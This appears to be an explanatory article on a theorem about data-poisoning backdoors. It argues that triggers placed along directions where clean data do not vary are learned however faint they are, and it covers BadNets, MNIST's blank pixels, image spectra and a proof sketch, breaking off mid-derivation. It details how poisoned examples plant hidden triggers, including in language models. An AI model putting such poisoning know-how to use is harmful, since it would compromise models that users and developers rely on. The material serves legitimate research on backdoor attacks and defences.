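# When backdoor triggers are guaranteed to be learned: clean data that do not vary along some direction

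## How a backdoor is planted through training data, and what counts as success

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model performs as its owner expects on ordinary inputs, but gives an answer the attacker chose in advance when the trigger is present. An attacker can plant a backdoor without access to the model by slipping altered examples into its training data. This is called data poisoning, and it is a practical concern because developers gather much of their training data from sources they do not control. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor in language models of up to 13 billion parameters with 250 doctored documents, about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

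In most backdoor research, experimenters design a trigger, train a model and count how often the trigger works. Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, instead studied when an attack is guaranteed to work. In one theorem, they show that if the clean data (the untouched examples) do not vary at all along some direction, a model will learn a trigger placed along that direction, however faint the trigger is.

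### The corner patch of 2017

The standard example is *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) names it as the first backdoor poisoning attack. Gu and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and an ordinary neural network that read 99.5% of them correctly. Their trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in the bottom-right corner of the image. They copied randomly chosen training images, added the trigger to the copies, gave them false labels and put them in the training set. In one version of the attack, they labelled each digit as the next one, so a 3 with the trigger was labelled "4". They then retrained the network without changing its architecture.

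The retrained network misread 0.48% of clean digits, against 0.50% for the original, so a user who tested it on clean images would have found nothing wrong. On digits with the patch, it gave the attacker's false labels 99.44% of the time. The same method worked on photographs of traffic signs. When the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, a network trained this way classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

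Before the digit experiment, Gu and colleagues checked that the bottom-right corner was dark in every clean image, so that no ordinary digit would set off the backdoor by accident.

### What the attacker may do

A threat model specifies what an attacker can do. In BadNets, the attacker is the outside firm that trains the network for the user. This firm can alter the data, but it can also change the training algorithm's settings or write the network's weights by hand. In some runs, Gu and colleagues had to adjust two of these settings, the step size and batch size, before training would converge.

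Wang and colleagues assume a much weaker attacker. The attacker chooses the trigger and the share of training examples that will carry it, then alters those examples and their labels. The learner, unaware of the changes, chooses a model and trains it as usual. In NIST's terms, this attacker controls training data but not the model. The attacker also needs some control of test data, because the backdoor is useful only if they can later put the trigger on an input. Recent work on defences often makes similar assumptions. For example, the detection method in *SCR* (2026) is designed to counter a malicious data contributor who has "no control over the victim model or training procedure".

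A guarantee of success means more when the attacker is weak, because a dishonest trainer can achieve everything a data contributor can, and more.

### The poisoned data, step by step

Wang and colleagues mainly study classification with two labels, 0 and 1. An input X is a list of p numbers (for an MNIST image, p = 784, one number per pixel), and Y is its label. The learner is meant to receive n pairs (X, Y) drawn independently from μ_cl, the distribution of clean data.

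The attacker fixes a trigger η, which is also a list of p numbers, and a poisoning ratio ρ between 0 and 1. For each of the n examples, imagine a biased coin that lands heads with probability ρ. On tails, the example passes through unchanged. On heads, the attacker adds the trigger, so that X becomes X + η, and writes 0 as the label, whatever the label was before. (The choice of 0 as the attacker's label is only a convention.) The altered examples have a distribution of their own, μ_bd, the backdoor data: the whole cloud of clean inputs, shifted by η, with label 0 throughout. What reaches the learner is a mixture of the two, the poisoned data:

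μ_poi = (1−ρ)μ_cl + ρμ_bd

With n = 1,000 and ρ = 0.05, about 50 examples carry the trigger. If the two labels were originally equally common, about 25 of those examples already had label 0, so the attacker changed only about 25 labels.

We can write the trigger as η = s·u, where the direction u has length 1 and the size s is positive. For a single bright pixel in the corner, u is 1 at that pixel and 0 at the other 783, and s is the brightness. A patch overwrites pixels instead of adding to them, but both give the same image if the corner pixel is black (zero) in every clean image.

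In this set-up the trigger has the same size in training as when the attacker later uses it. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) treats the two sizes separately, because an attacker who can exaggerate the trigger freely in the training data may later be limited to something like a sticker on a stop sign. The training strength is the trigger's size in the poisoned training examples, and the test strength is its size when the attacker uses it.

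### Regression function and statistical risk

An input does not always settle its label. A hastily written digit might be a 1 or a 7, and people who wrote the same shape may have meant different things. The regression function gives, for each input x, the true probability that the label is 1:

f_cl(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), with (X, Y) drawn from μ_cl

Every backdoor example has label 0, so the regression function for the backdoor data is f_bd(x) = 0. The mixture μ_poi has its own regression function, f_poi, which is what a learner trained on poisoned data estimates.

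A learned model is an estimate of such a function. It assigns each input a number between 0 and 1, and the predicted label is 1 if that number exceeds 1/2 and 0 otherwise. We write f̂_cl for the model the learner would have obtained from clean data, and f̂_poi for the model it obtains from the poisoned data. A loss function ℓ measures the gap between estimate and truth. Under squared error, for example, an estimate of 0.6 has a loss of 0.01 when the true probability is 0.7.

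Statistical risk is the average of this cost, taken over the inputs that the model may meet and also over all the training sets of size n that chance might have dealt the learner. There is one risk for clean inputs and one for inputs with the trigger:

r_cl(f̂) = E[ ℓ(f̂(X), f_cl(X)) ], with X drawn from the clean inputs

r_bd(f̂) = E[ ℓ(f̂(X), 0) ], with X drawn from the backdoor inputs

A model that matched f_cl exactly would have zero risk on clean data but would still mislabel some of the ambiguous digits, so risk in this sense is not an error rate.

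### Two goals and two ways to score them

The attacker wants the poisoned model to do as well on clean inputs as a clean model would, so that nobody becomes suspicious, and to answer 0 whenever the trigger is present. Raising the poisoning ratio makes the trigger more reliable but lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Wang and colleagues added a faint 2-by-2 patch (brightness 5 on a scale of 255) to MNIST digits. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the model classified 99% of clean images correctly, but the trigger worked on only 41% of the images with the patch. At 5%, both figures were 98%. At 99%, the trigger always worked, but accuracy on clean images fell to 42%.

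Experimenters usually report these two percentages. Clean accuracy is the share of clean inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs to which it gives the attacker's label. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, repeated the corner-patch attack with simple classifiers. With 5% of its MNIST training images poisoned, a logistic regression reached a clean accuracy of 90.1%, compared with 90.05% without poison, and an attack success rate of 98.6%. They measured attack success only on images whose true class was not the attacker's target, because if the target is 0, a model can label a triggered 0 as 0 without having learned the trigger.

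A low attack success rate may occur without any attack, because a cleanly trained model also sends some triggered images to the attacker's class through ordinary confusion. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, measured this rate at 0.1% for trucks and deer and 6.1% for dogs and cats.

Wang and colleagues define success through risk instead. In their Definition 2, an attack is successful if

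max{ r_cl(f̂_poi), r_bd(f̂_poi) } ≲ r_cl(f̂_cl)

The sign ≲ means that the ratio of the left side to the right side stays below some constant C as n grows without limit. The right side is the risk, on clean inputs, of a model trained without poisoned data. For many standard methods, this risk shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. The backdoor succeeds in the rate sense if the poisoned model's risk, on both clean and triggered inputs, stays at most a constant multiple of this risk as n grows.

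An invented example shows how much this can differ from an attack success rate. Suppose the clean model's risk is 1/√n under squared error, and attacks A and B both leave the risk on clean data at that level. The risk on backdoor data is 5/√n under attack A and 0.01 at every sample size under attack B. For simplicity, assume the poisoned model gives the same estimate for every triggered input, so that the estimate is the square root of the risk.

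| n | Clean model's risk | A: backdoor risk | A: estimate | A: attack success rate | B: backdoor risk | B: estimate | B: attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 100% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.07 | 100% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 100% |

Attack A is successful by Definition 2 because its backdoor risk is five times the yardstick at every n, even though it fails on every input when there are a hundred training examples. Attack B works on every input, but it is unsuccessful by the same definition because its risk keeps growing relative to the yardstick as n increases, from ten times at a million examples to a hundred times at a hundred million.

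A low backdoor risk implies that the attack works on most triggered inputs, but the converse does not hold. Under squared error, a triggered input that does not receive the attacker's label has an estimate above 1/2, and therefore an error above 1/4. The share of such inputs can therefore be at most four times the backdoor risk. If the clean model's risk goes to zero, an attack that succeeds in the rate sense will eventually work on nearly every triggered input. How much data this takes depends on C, which the definition leaves open. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) object in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that C may be very large. Their own definition requires the attacker's label with probability at least 1−δ, for a failure probability δ fixed in advance.

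### Variance along a direction

Whether a model learns a trigger depends on how the clean data are spread out, and the spread can differ greatly from one direction to another. For any direction u of length 1, each input x has a coordinate along u, found by multiplying x and u entry by entry and adding the products. The variance along u is the variance of this coordinate across the clean inputs, that is, its average squared distance from its mean. If u picks out one pixel, this is the variance of the pixel's brightness. A pixel near the middle of a digit image varies a lot because it is ink in some images and paper in others, while the corner pixel in the BadNets experiment did not vary.

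The p × p covariance matrix Σ gives the variance along any direction u through the formula uᵀΣu. Its entry in row i and column j measures how much coordinates i and j rise and fall together, and its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual coordinates.

An eigenvector of the covariance matrix Σ is a direction u that Σ stretches or shrinks without turning, so Σu = σu for some number σ, called its eigenvalue. This eigenvalue is the variance of the data along u. The matrix always has p eigenvectors at right angles to one another, and the one with the smallest eigenvalue is a direction along which the data vary least.

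Wang and colleagues use a two-dimensional case in their simulations. The two classes are clouds of points centred at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), each with a diagonal covariance matrix whose diagonal entries are 3 and 1/2. Within a class, the variance is therefore 3 horizontally, 1/2 vertically and 1.75 along a 45-degree line. The eigenvectors of the matrix lie along the two axes, and the vertical one has the smaller eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue were zero, every clean point would lie on the horizontal axis.

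The dark corner of the MNIST images is the same situation in 784 dimensions. Gu and colleagues chose it to avoid false alarms, which also meant that their trigger lay along a direction in which the clean images had no variance. Their attack worked, but an experiment with one kind of network and one bright patch cannot show whether it worked because the corner was empty, or whether a patch too faint to see would also have worked. It also leaves open which properties of the clean data guarantee that a model will learn the trigger.

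## What it means for clean data to be degenerate along a direction

Clean data are degenerate along a direction u if every clean input has the same coordinate along u. That is, there is a constant c such that uᵀX = c with probability 1 when X comes from the clean distribution. For the corner pixel of an MNIST image, c = 0 because the pixel is always black. The constant can be any number. If a camera had a faulty pixel with the value 200 in every picture, its pictures would be degenerate along that pixel, with c = 200.

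### Four equivalent statements

For a direction u of length 1, the following statements are equivalent:

1. The marginal distribution of X along u, meaning the distribution of the single number uᵀX, has all its probability at one point c.
2. The support of the clean inputs lies inside the hyperplane {x : uᵀx = c}. A hyperplane is a flat set with one dimension fewer than the space around it, such as a line in the plane.
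3. The variance along u is zero: uᵀΣu = 0.
4. Σu = 0. In other words, u lies in the null space of the covariance matrix and is an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero.

Wang and colleagues state their condition as a one-point marginal, and the hyperplane statement is its geometric form. A one-point marginal has zero variance. Conversely, the variance is an average of squared distances from the mean, which are never negative, so if the variance is zero, all the distances must be zero (apart from cases with probability zero). To prove the last statement, let R be the symmetric square root of Σ, so that Σ = R². Then uᵀΣu is the squared length of Ru. If it is zero, then Ru = 0, and so Σu = R(Ru) = 0.

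Data can be degenerate along a direction even when every column varies. Suppose x₁ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and x₂ = 1 − x₁. Each column has variance 1/4, and their covariance is −1/4. But both possible inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), have the coordinate 1/√2 along u = (1, 1)/√2, so the variance along u is zero and u is in the null space of the covariance matrix.

Peinemann and colleagues use a slightly stricter notion, an "unused" direction, along which the clean data have zero mean as well as zero variance. Subtracting the mean from every input makes the two notions equivalent.

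### Cases that only look degenerate

A direction with a variance of one millionth is not degenerate, so the guarantee for arbitrarily faint triggers does not cover it. A learner can still use a direction with low variance. In *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (2024), researchers trained neural networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, keeping only the part of each photograph that lay along certain bands of eigenvectors. The part in the lowest-variance bands was invisible to the human eye, yet networks trained on it still classified the images with some accuracy. They could have learned nothing from a degenerate direction, because every image has the same coordinate along it.

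Data on a curved surface can have few dimensions without having any degenerate direction. The surface of an ordinary ball is two-dimensional, but no plane contains it. If points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in p dimensions, each point's squared coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry the variance is 1/p in every direction. The same can happen with a curve. A single number t specifies each point on (t, t², t³), but no plane contains the curve. Wang and colleagues say that low-rank data, which do have degenerate directions, are particularly common in high dimensions. Their first citation for this is a survey of manifold learning for images, which deals largely with curved surfaces. A fixed trigger moves almost every point off a sphere, so an attack may well succeed there, but the premise of their theorem does not hold.

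A small sample can also look flat when the distribution is not. Two points always lie on a line, for example, and three on a plane. *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (2022) notes that a covariance matrix computed from n examples has a rank (its number of non-zero eigenvalues) no larger than the smaller of n and p. Subtracting the sample mean lowers the limit from n to n − 1. The news20 set of newsgroup posts, listed in the online data collection LIBSVM, has 15,935 training documents and 62,061 features, so the sample has zero variance along at least 46,127 independent directions, whatever the documents contain. A new document with an unusual combination of words would differ from the sample along many of them. In the theorem, n grows while p stays fixed, so this kind of flatness eventually disappears.

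Rare features can also make a direction look degenerate when it is not. Suppose that a pixel has ink in one clean image out of 50,000. The chance that it stays blank throughout a training set of 10,000 images is (1 − 1/50,000)^10,000, or about 82%. The pixel then looks constant, although its true variance is small and positive. If a feature never appears in n independent examples, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its probability is below about 3/n. A finite sample can establish exact degeneracy only if we also know something about how the data were generated.

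Wang and colleagues' theorem for classifiers requires each class to have a one-point marginal along u, but does not require both classes to have the same point. Read literally, the condition allows every input with label 0 to have coordinate 0 and every input with label 1 to have coordinate 1. The variance within each class is then zero, but the variance over all clean data is λ(1−λ), where λ is the share of examples with label 1. This is 1/4 if the classes are equally common. The coordinate along u then determines the label, and a trigger along u can move inputs from one class onto the other. Their theorem for generative models rules this case out because it applies the one-point condition to the clean inputs as a whole.

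### Raw inputs and features

In Wang and colleagues' set-up, X can be the raw input or an embedding, which is the list of numbers (features) that an inner layer of a neural network computes from the input. Clean data can be degenerate in one and not in the other. For example, a layer that multiplies the input by a matrix W turns the trigger s·u into s·Wu. If Wu = 0, the trigger has no effect on the features, even if the raw data are degenerate along u. Conversely, many networks contain neurons that output zero unless their combined input passes a threshold. If no clean input activates one of these neurons, the features are degenerate along it, even though every pixel may vary. An attacker who can alter only the raw input usually cannot exploit this by adding a fixed vector to the features, because the layers in between make the same input change affect the features by different amounts for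 different inputs.

Gu and colleagues found something close to this in their traffic-sign network. After training on poisoned data, three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer (the last layer that scans the image for local patterns) were active only when the trigger was present. The poisoning had created these neurons, so they do not show that a clean network would have had spare directions. The neurons were probably not completely inactive on clean images either. Gu and colleagues multiplied the neurons' input weights by 100 and then retrained the network's final layers on clean Swedish signs. Accuracy on clean signs fell from 74.9% to 59.4%, which would be surprising if the neurons had contributed nothing on those images.

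Networks trained without poison can also have nearly degenerate features. *Relationship between manifold smoothness and adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2020) found that, in networks with 200-neuron layers, the ten leading eigenvectors of a layer's activity accounted for more than 95% of the variance, leaving less than 5% for the other 190. The researchers trained these networks with an unusual layer-by-layer method, so the figure may not carry over to standard networks.

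### Blank pixels in MNIST

MNIST has exactly degenerate directions, at least among its own 70,000 images. *Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (2019) reports that 65 of the 784 pixels are zero in every image. Any linear combination of these pixels is also a degenerate direction, so an attacker can choose a trigger direction from a 65-dimensional space.

The blank pixels come from how the makers of MNIST prepared the images. They shrank each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, according to the data set's description on Hugging Face, then placed the digit's centre of mass at the middle of a 28-by-28 field, as *The MNIST Database* explains. A lopsided digit can therefore extend into the four-pixel border around the central 20-by-20 area. If they had centred the box instead, that border would have been blank in every image, and at least 384 pixels would have been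 constant.

The count also depends on the number of images checked. In the blog post *Kaggle Digit Recognizer* (2013), Mark Needham found 109 constant pixels in a sample of 1,000 digits, but only 76 in the full file of 42,000. Only 65 are constant in the complete collection, so at least 44 of the original 109 do vary, but too rarely to have done so in the sample.

The lower-right corner, where both Gu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues put their patches, is among the pixels that stay blank. All four pixels of a 2-by-2 patch there are on Needham's list of 109, which agrees with Gu and colleagues' own check. LIBSVM's data format omits zeros, so the number of features it lists for a set of images should be the position of the last pixel with ink in any of them. It lists 780 for the training images and 778 for the test images, so the last four pixels of the bottom row are blank in all 70,000.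 Pixel 780, just to their left, was blank in all of Needham's 1,000 digits but has ink in at least one training image.

In other collections of digits, even the corner may occasionally have ink. By the 3/n rule, a blank corner in all 70,000 images is consistent with ink there in up to one image in 23,000. LIBSVM also lists an enlarged version of MNIST with 8.1 million images and 784 features, so at least one of those images has ink in the last pixel.

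### Photographs

*Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) found that in photographs of faces and patches of everyday scenes, the variances of individual pixels are comparable across the whole image, so there is no such blank corner. The directions with little variance are mixtures of pixels. For example, if two neighbouring pixels each have variance v and their correlation is 0.98, the variance is 1.98v along (1, 1)/√2, where both brighten together, but only 0.02v along (1, −1)/√2, where one brightens as the other darkens.

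The covariance spectrum, the list of eigenvalues from largest to smallest, shows how much the variance differs between directions. For the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10, with p = 3,072, *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) found that the j-th eigenvalue falls roughly as j^−1.29 over the first hundred. On this curve, the hundredth eigenvalue is about 1/380 of the first. If the curve continued to the end, which the fit does not establish, the last eigenvalue would be about 1/32,000 of the first, a very low variance but not zero.

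CIFAR-10 is fairly typical in this respect. Levi and Oz (2023), in *The Underlying Scaling Laws and Universal Statistical Structure of Complex Datasets*, describe image spectra as having about ten large eigenvalues, a bulk that falls as i^(−1−α), and a long tail of small ones. According to *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025), which reviews their work, α is at most 1/2 in all the real image sets they studied. The CIFAR-10 fit above corresponds to α = 0.29. *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* instead describes the CIFAR-10 decay as exponential, which also never reaches zero.

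The smallest eigenvalues in a spectrum are hard to measure because rounding errors can be as large as the eigenvalues themselves. *How Many Directions Must a Truncated Diffusion Sampler Retain?* (2026) therefore fits only the more reliable part of the spectrum, which for 16-by-16 colour patches of CIFAR images (768 coordinates) runs from the 8th to the 192nd eigenvalue. We can tell from a computed spectrum alone that the variance along a direction is tiny, but not that it is exactly zero.

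### Intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a data set is roughly how many numbers are needed to locate a point on the surface where the data lie. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) estimated it for seven image collections, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet, and found that it was far below the number of pixels per image. A low intrinsic dimension does not necessarily mean that the images leave most directions unused.

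The exact values depend heavily on the method. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) compared eight estimators on 698 images of a sculpted face. The images have 4,096 pixels but differ only in camera position (two numbers) and lighting (one), so the true dimension should be 3. The estimates ranged from 3.5 to 25.7. They ranged from 7.9 to 84.7 for the digit 1 in MNIST, where researchers expect a value between 8 and 11. *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2019) used three estimators and obtained 13, 29 and 37 for MNIST as a whole, and 9, 26 and 28 for a version of CIFAR-10 with 1,024 coordinates. The values also depend on what the images show. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) estimated a dimension of about 40 for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing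 pictures, even after shrinking them to 144 pixels. The researchers attribute the high value partly to the larger area that the clothes cover.

None of these figures is a count of degenerate directions. If the CIFAR-10 photographs lay in a flat 28-dimensional set, their covariance matrix would have at most 28 non-zero eigenvalues, but the first hundred follow the power law. If the estimates are even roughly right, the photographs lie on a curved surface that extends in many more directions than it has dimensions.

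### Tables and text

Peinemann and colleagues suggest three places where unused directions might occur: blank pixels, categorical attributes that never change, and images that lie on a lower-dimensional surface in the input space. As the sphere shows, such a surface leaves a direction unused only if it lies within a hyperplane. To test their result for unused directions, they added a column of zeros to the clean data instead of looking for such a direction in their seven data sets. Their experiment therefore doesn't show how often real tables contain a constant column.

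Coded categories are a more dependable source of exactly degenerate directions. LIBSVM's version of Connect-4, a board-game data set with 67,557 positions, has three columns of zeros and ones for each of the 42 cells, one for each player and one for a blank. A cell is in exactly one of these states, so its three columns always add up to 1. This gives 42 degenerate directions, one per cell, even if every column varies. The encoding guarantees that they remain degenerate when new positions are added. To use one of these directions, an attacker would have to add the same amount to all three columns of a cell. The result would not describe any possible board, and a simple format check would reject it.

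If each document is a list of word counts, a word that never occurs gives a column of zeros. Most absent words are only rare, though. The news20 files have 62,061 features in the training documents and 62,060 in the test documents, so the last feature occurs in training but in none of the 3,993 test documents. A string of characters that an attacker invents as a trigger comes closer to exact degeneracy, because clean documents will almost never contain it.

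## Why a trigger in a degenerate direction is learned: the theorem and its proof

Suppose that all clean inputs lie on a horizontal line in the plane, between −1 and 1, with label 0 on the left half and label 1 on the right half. The vertical direction is then degenerate. A trigger of size s pointing straight up moves every poisoned copy onto a parallel line a distance s above the first, where every example has label 0. The two lines share no points, so the poison never gives the same input conflicting labels, and a model that can treat the lines differently can label both correctly. Wang and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a drawing of this kind.

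A straight boundary is enough in this case. With x₁ as the horizontal position and x₂ as the height, a classifier can predict label 1 whenever x₁ − x₂/s is positive. On the lower line, x₂ = 0, so the right half correctly gets label 1. On the upper line, x₂ = s, so only points with x₁ above 1 would get label 1, and there are no data there. The rule multiplies the height by 1/s, which is 100 when s = 0.01. A smaller trigger needs a larger multiplier, but one exists for every s above zero.

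### The general bound

Wang and colleagues derive their result for degenerate data from a more general one, Theorem 1, which also applies when clean and backdoor data overlap. It uses a third risk, the poisoned model's error on the poisoned mixture itself:

r_poi(f̂_poi) = E[ ℓ(f̂_poi(X), f_poi(X)) ], with X drawn from the poisoned inputs

This is ordinary learning error: it measures how well the learner has estimated f_poi from n examples.

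The theorem also needs a measure of how far clean inputs stray along the trigger's direction. Let m₀ and m₁ be the mean clean inputs with labels 0 and 1. For each label i, let h_i(r) be the probability that a clean input with that label has a coordinate along u at least r away from the coordinate of m_i. Write H for the larger of h₀(s/4) and h₁(s/4). Then, at every sample size n,

r_cl(f̂_poi) ≤ r_poi(f̂_poi)/(1−ρ) + C·(H/(1−ρ))^α

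r_bd(f̂_poi) ≤ r_poi(f̂_poi)/ρ + C·(H/ρ)^α

The constants C and α come from the loss function, which must satisfy |ℓ(a, b) − ℓ(a, c)| ≤ C|b − c|^α, with α between 0 and 1. Squared error satisfies this with C = 2 and α = 1. The trigger must also be long enough that s ≥ 4uᵀ(m₁ − m₀), four times the distance along u from the mean of class 0 to the mean of class 1. In the two-line picture this distance is zero, because the class means differ only horizontally.

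The first term in each bound is learning error, which usually shrinks as n grows. The second is a bias from the overlap of clean and backdoor data. It does not depend on n, so more data will not reduce it if the trigger and the clean distribution stay fixed.

The factors 1/(1−ρ) and 1/ρ cover the worst cases, where the learning error is all on clean inputs or all on backdoor inputs. Clean inputs make up a share 1−ρ of the mixture, and the loss is never negative, so the average loss on clean inputs is at most 1/(1−ρ) times the average over the mixture. The same reasoning gives 1/ρ for backdoor inputs. At ρ = 0.05 the factors are about 1.05 and 20. The second is large because all the error could come from the 5% of inputs that carry the trigger.

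### Where the bias comes from

Let q_cl(x) and q_bd(x) be the densities of clean and backdoor inputs at x. Given an input x from the poisoned mixture, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it carries the trigger:

w(x) = ρq_bd(x) / [ (1−ρ)q_cl(x) + ρq_bd(x) ]

If it does, its label is 0. If it does not, its label is 1 with probability f_cl(x). So the regression function of the mixture is

f_poi(x) = (1 − w(x))·f_cl(x)

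and the gap between the clean and the poisoned regression functions is f_cl(x) − f_poi(x) = w(x)·f_cl(x). On clean inputs, this product is non-zero only where backdoor inputs also occur (so that w is positive) and the clean label can be 1 (so that f_cl is positive). An overlap in a region where clean inputs always have label 0 does no harm, since the attacker's label agrees with the true one.

Call the average gap on clean inputs B_cl. On backdoor inputs the target is 0, so the gap there is f_poi(x) itself, and we can call its average B_bd. Written out as integrals, both contain the same product q_cl·q_bd·f_cl, divided by the density of the mixture. The only difference is a factor of ρ in one and 1−ρ in the other. Therefore

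B_bd = B_cl·(1−ρ)/ρ

With 5% poison, the overlap distorts answers on triggered inputs 19 times as much, on average, as answers on clean inputs. An attacker who checks only clean accuracy could therefore miss the problem. But if the bias is zero on either kind of input, it is zero on both.

To get from these averages to risks, Wang and colleagues split the poisoned model's error into two terms. The loss of f̂_poi against f_cl is at most its loss against f_poi plus C times the α-th power of the gap between f_poi and f_cl. On clean inputs, the first term averages at most r_poi/(1−ρ). Since α is at most 1, Jensen's inequality bounds the average of the second by C·B_cl^α. The same method bounds the backdoor risk, using B_bd.

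It remains to bound B_cl in terms of H. Clean inputs with label 1 that lie at least s/2 from m₁ along u have probability h₁(s/2) within class 1. The gap is at most 1, so these inputs contribute at most H to the average. The trigger raises coordinates by s, so any backdoor input within s/2 of m₁ started at least s/2 below m₁. That is at least s/2 from the class mean if the input came from class 1, and the condition on the trigger's length makes it at least s/4 below m₀ if the input came from class 0. Backdoor inputs therefore fall within s/2 of m₁ with probability at most H, and this region contributes at most ρH/(1−ρ) to B_cl. The two contributions add up to H/(1−ρ), which is the bias in the first bound. Multiplying by (1−ρ)/ρ gives H/ρ for the second.

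This argument differs slightly from the published one, in which Wang and colleagues use a lemma that counts inputs on both sides of the class means. Counting both sides would require a limit on the distance between the means in either direction. Only inputs on the lower side can make the argument fail, so the theorem's condition is sufficient as stated.

### When the direction is degenerate

Theorem 4 applies the bound to a direction u along which each class has a one-point marginal. It states that any attack with η = s·u and s > 0 succeeds in the rate sense.

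Take the case where all clean inputs have the same coordinate c along u. No input strays from its class mean along u, so H = 0 for every s above zero. The class means have the same coordinate too, so the condition on the trigger's length becomes s ≥ 0. Both bias terms disappear, leaving

r_cl(f̂_poi) ≤ r_poi(f̂_poi)/(1−ρ) and r_bd(f̂_poi) ≤ r_poi(f̂_poi)/ρ

The last step assumes that r_poi(f̂_poi) shrinks at the same rate as r_cl(f̂_cl), the risk of a model trained on clean data. If ρ is fixed, both of the poisoned model's risks are then at most a constant multiple of the clean model's risk, as Definition 2 requires. (The published proof prints ≳ instead of ≲ in its final line, but the correct direction follows from the steps before it.)

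The trigger's size s appears in neither inequality, so the theorem allows triggers of any size. The size can still affect r_poi, because a function that has to change within a distance of 0.01 may be harder to learn than one that can change within a distance of 1. The assumption about learning rates allows for this difficulty but does not quantify it.

Peinemann and colleagues object that the constant in the comparison with a clean model may be very large. But the two inequalities above hold at every n with known constants, so measuring the poisoned model's risk on the mixture would give an explicit upper bound on its backdoor risk.

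Theorem 4 also allows the two classes to have different coordinates, c₀ and c₁. Backdoor inputs then have coordinates c₀ + s and c₁ + s, so they can overlap with clean inputs with label 1, which have coordinate c₁, only if s = c₁ − c₀. A trigger of this size moves class 0 to where class 1 is, and the attack can fail. For example, suppose that the classes are equally common, that x₂ equals the label, and that x₁ has the same distribution in both classes. With s = 1 and ρ = 0.05, triggered inputs from class 0 land among clean inputs with label 1, where f_poi = 0.95. Even a perfect learner gives them label 1, which is the opposite of the trigger's intended effect. The theorem, read literally, is therefore false for this size. At any other size, there is no overlap with class 1 and no bias.

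### An example with numbers

In the example of the two lines, suppose the clean inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The label is 1 with probability 0.9 on the right half and 0.1 on the left half, so there is some ambiguity. The attacker uses ρ = 0.05 and a vertical trigger of size 0.01. With n = 10,000, the learner receives about 9,500 clean examples and 500 with the trigger.

| Place | Expected examples | With label 1 | f_cl | f_bd | f_poi |
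|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower line, left half | 4,750 | 475 | 0.1 | undefined | 0.1 |
| Lower line, right half | 4,750 | 4,275 | 0.9 | undefined | 0.9 |
| Upper line, left half | 250 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| Upper line, right half | 250 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 |

The clean regression function is undefined on the upper line because clean inputs never occur there. A model trained on clean data still gives an output there, which will be about 0.9 above the right half if the model ignores height. Poisoning sets the function to zero on the upper line and leaves its values on the lower line unchanged.

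If the trigger instead points sideways, with its size still 0.01, backdoor inputs are spread evenly between −0.99 and 1.01, so nearly all of them land among clean inputs. Clean and backdoor inputs have the same density where they overlap, so w = 0.05 and f_poi is 0.95 times f_cl. It falls from 0.9 to 0.855 on the right half and from 0.1 to 0.095 on the left. A perfect learner would still give label 1 to every triggered input between 0 and 1, which is half of them. Nearly all the others land on the left half, where the label would have been 0 without poison. Only the 0.5% that land beyond 1 get label 0 because of the attack. The average gap is about 0.025 on clean inputs and 0.475 on triggered ones, which agrees with the factor of 19.

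The vertical trigger has no such bias, so only learning error matters. Suppose the model's squared error on the mixture averages 0.001. Its clean risk is then at most 0.00105 and its backdoor risk at most 0.02. The fraction of inputs on which the trigger fails is, on average, at most four times the backdoor risk, so at most 8%.

### The same argument without densities

This proof has a technical gap. Wang and colleagues define the class distributions ν₀ and ν₁ as densities and prove Theorem 1 with integrals over the whole space. Theorem 4 then applies Theorem 1 to degenerate data, which have no density on that space. In the example, the inputs lie on a line in the plane, and any density on the plane would give the line zero probability because it has zero area.

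We can close this gap by defining w(x) directly as the conditional probability that an input carries the trigger given that it equals x. This probability exists whether or not the data have densities. When there is no overlap, a simpler argument works. Wang and colleagues do not state the following version, but it follows from their definitions in a few lines.

Suppose there is a set A that contains a clean input X with probability 1 and the shifted input X + η with probability 0. Mathematicians call two such distributions mutually singular. For degenerate data, A is the hyperplane {x : uᵀx = c}, and the trigger moves every point out of it. An input's position then reveals whether it carries the trigger. So f_poi equals f_cl on A and 0 outside A, apart from cases with probability zero. Averaging the loss separately over the clean and backdoor inputs in the mixture gives

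r_poi(f̂_poi) = (1−ρ)·r_cl(f̂_poi) + ρ·r_bd(f̂_poi)

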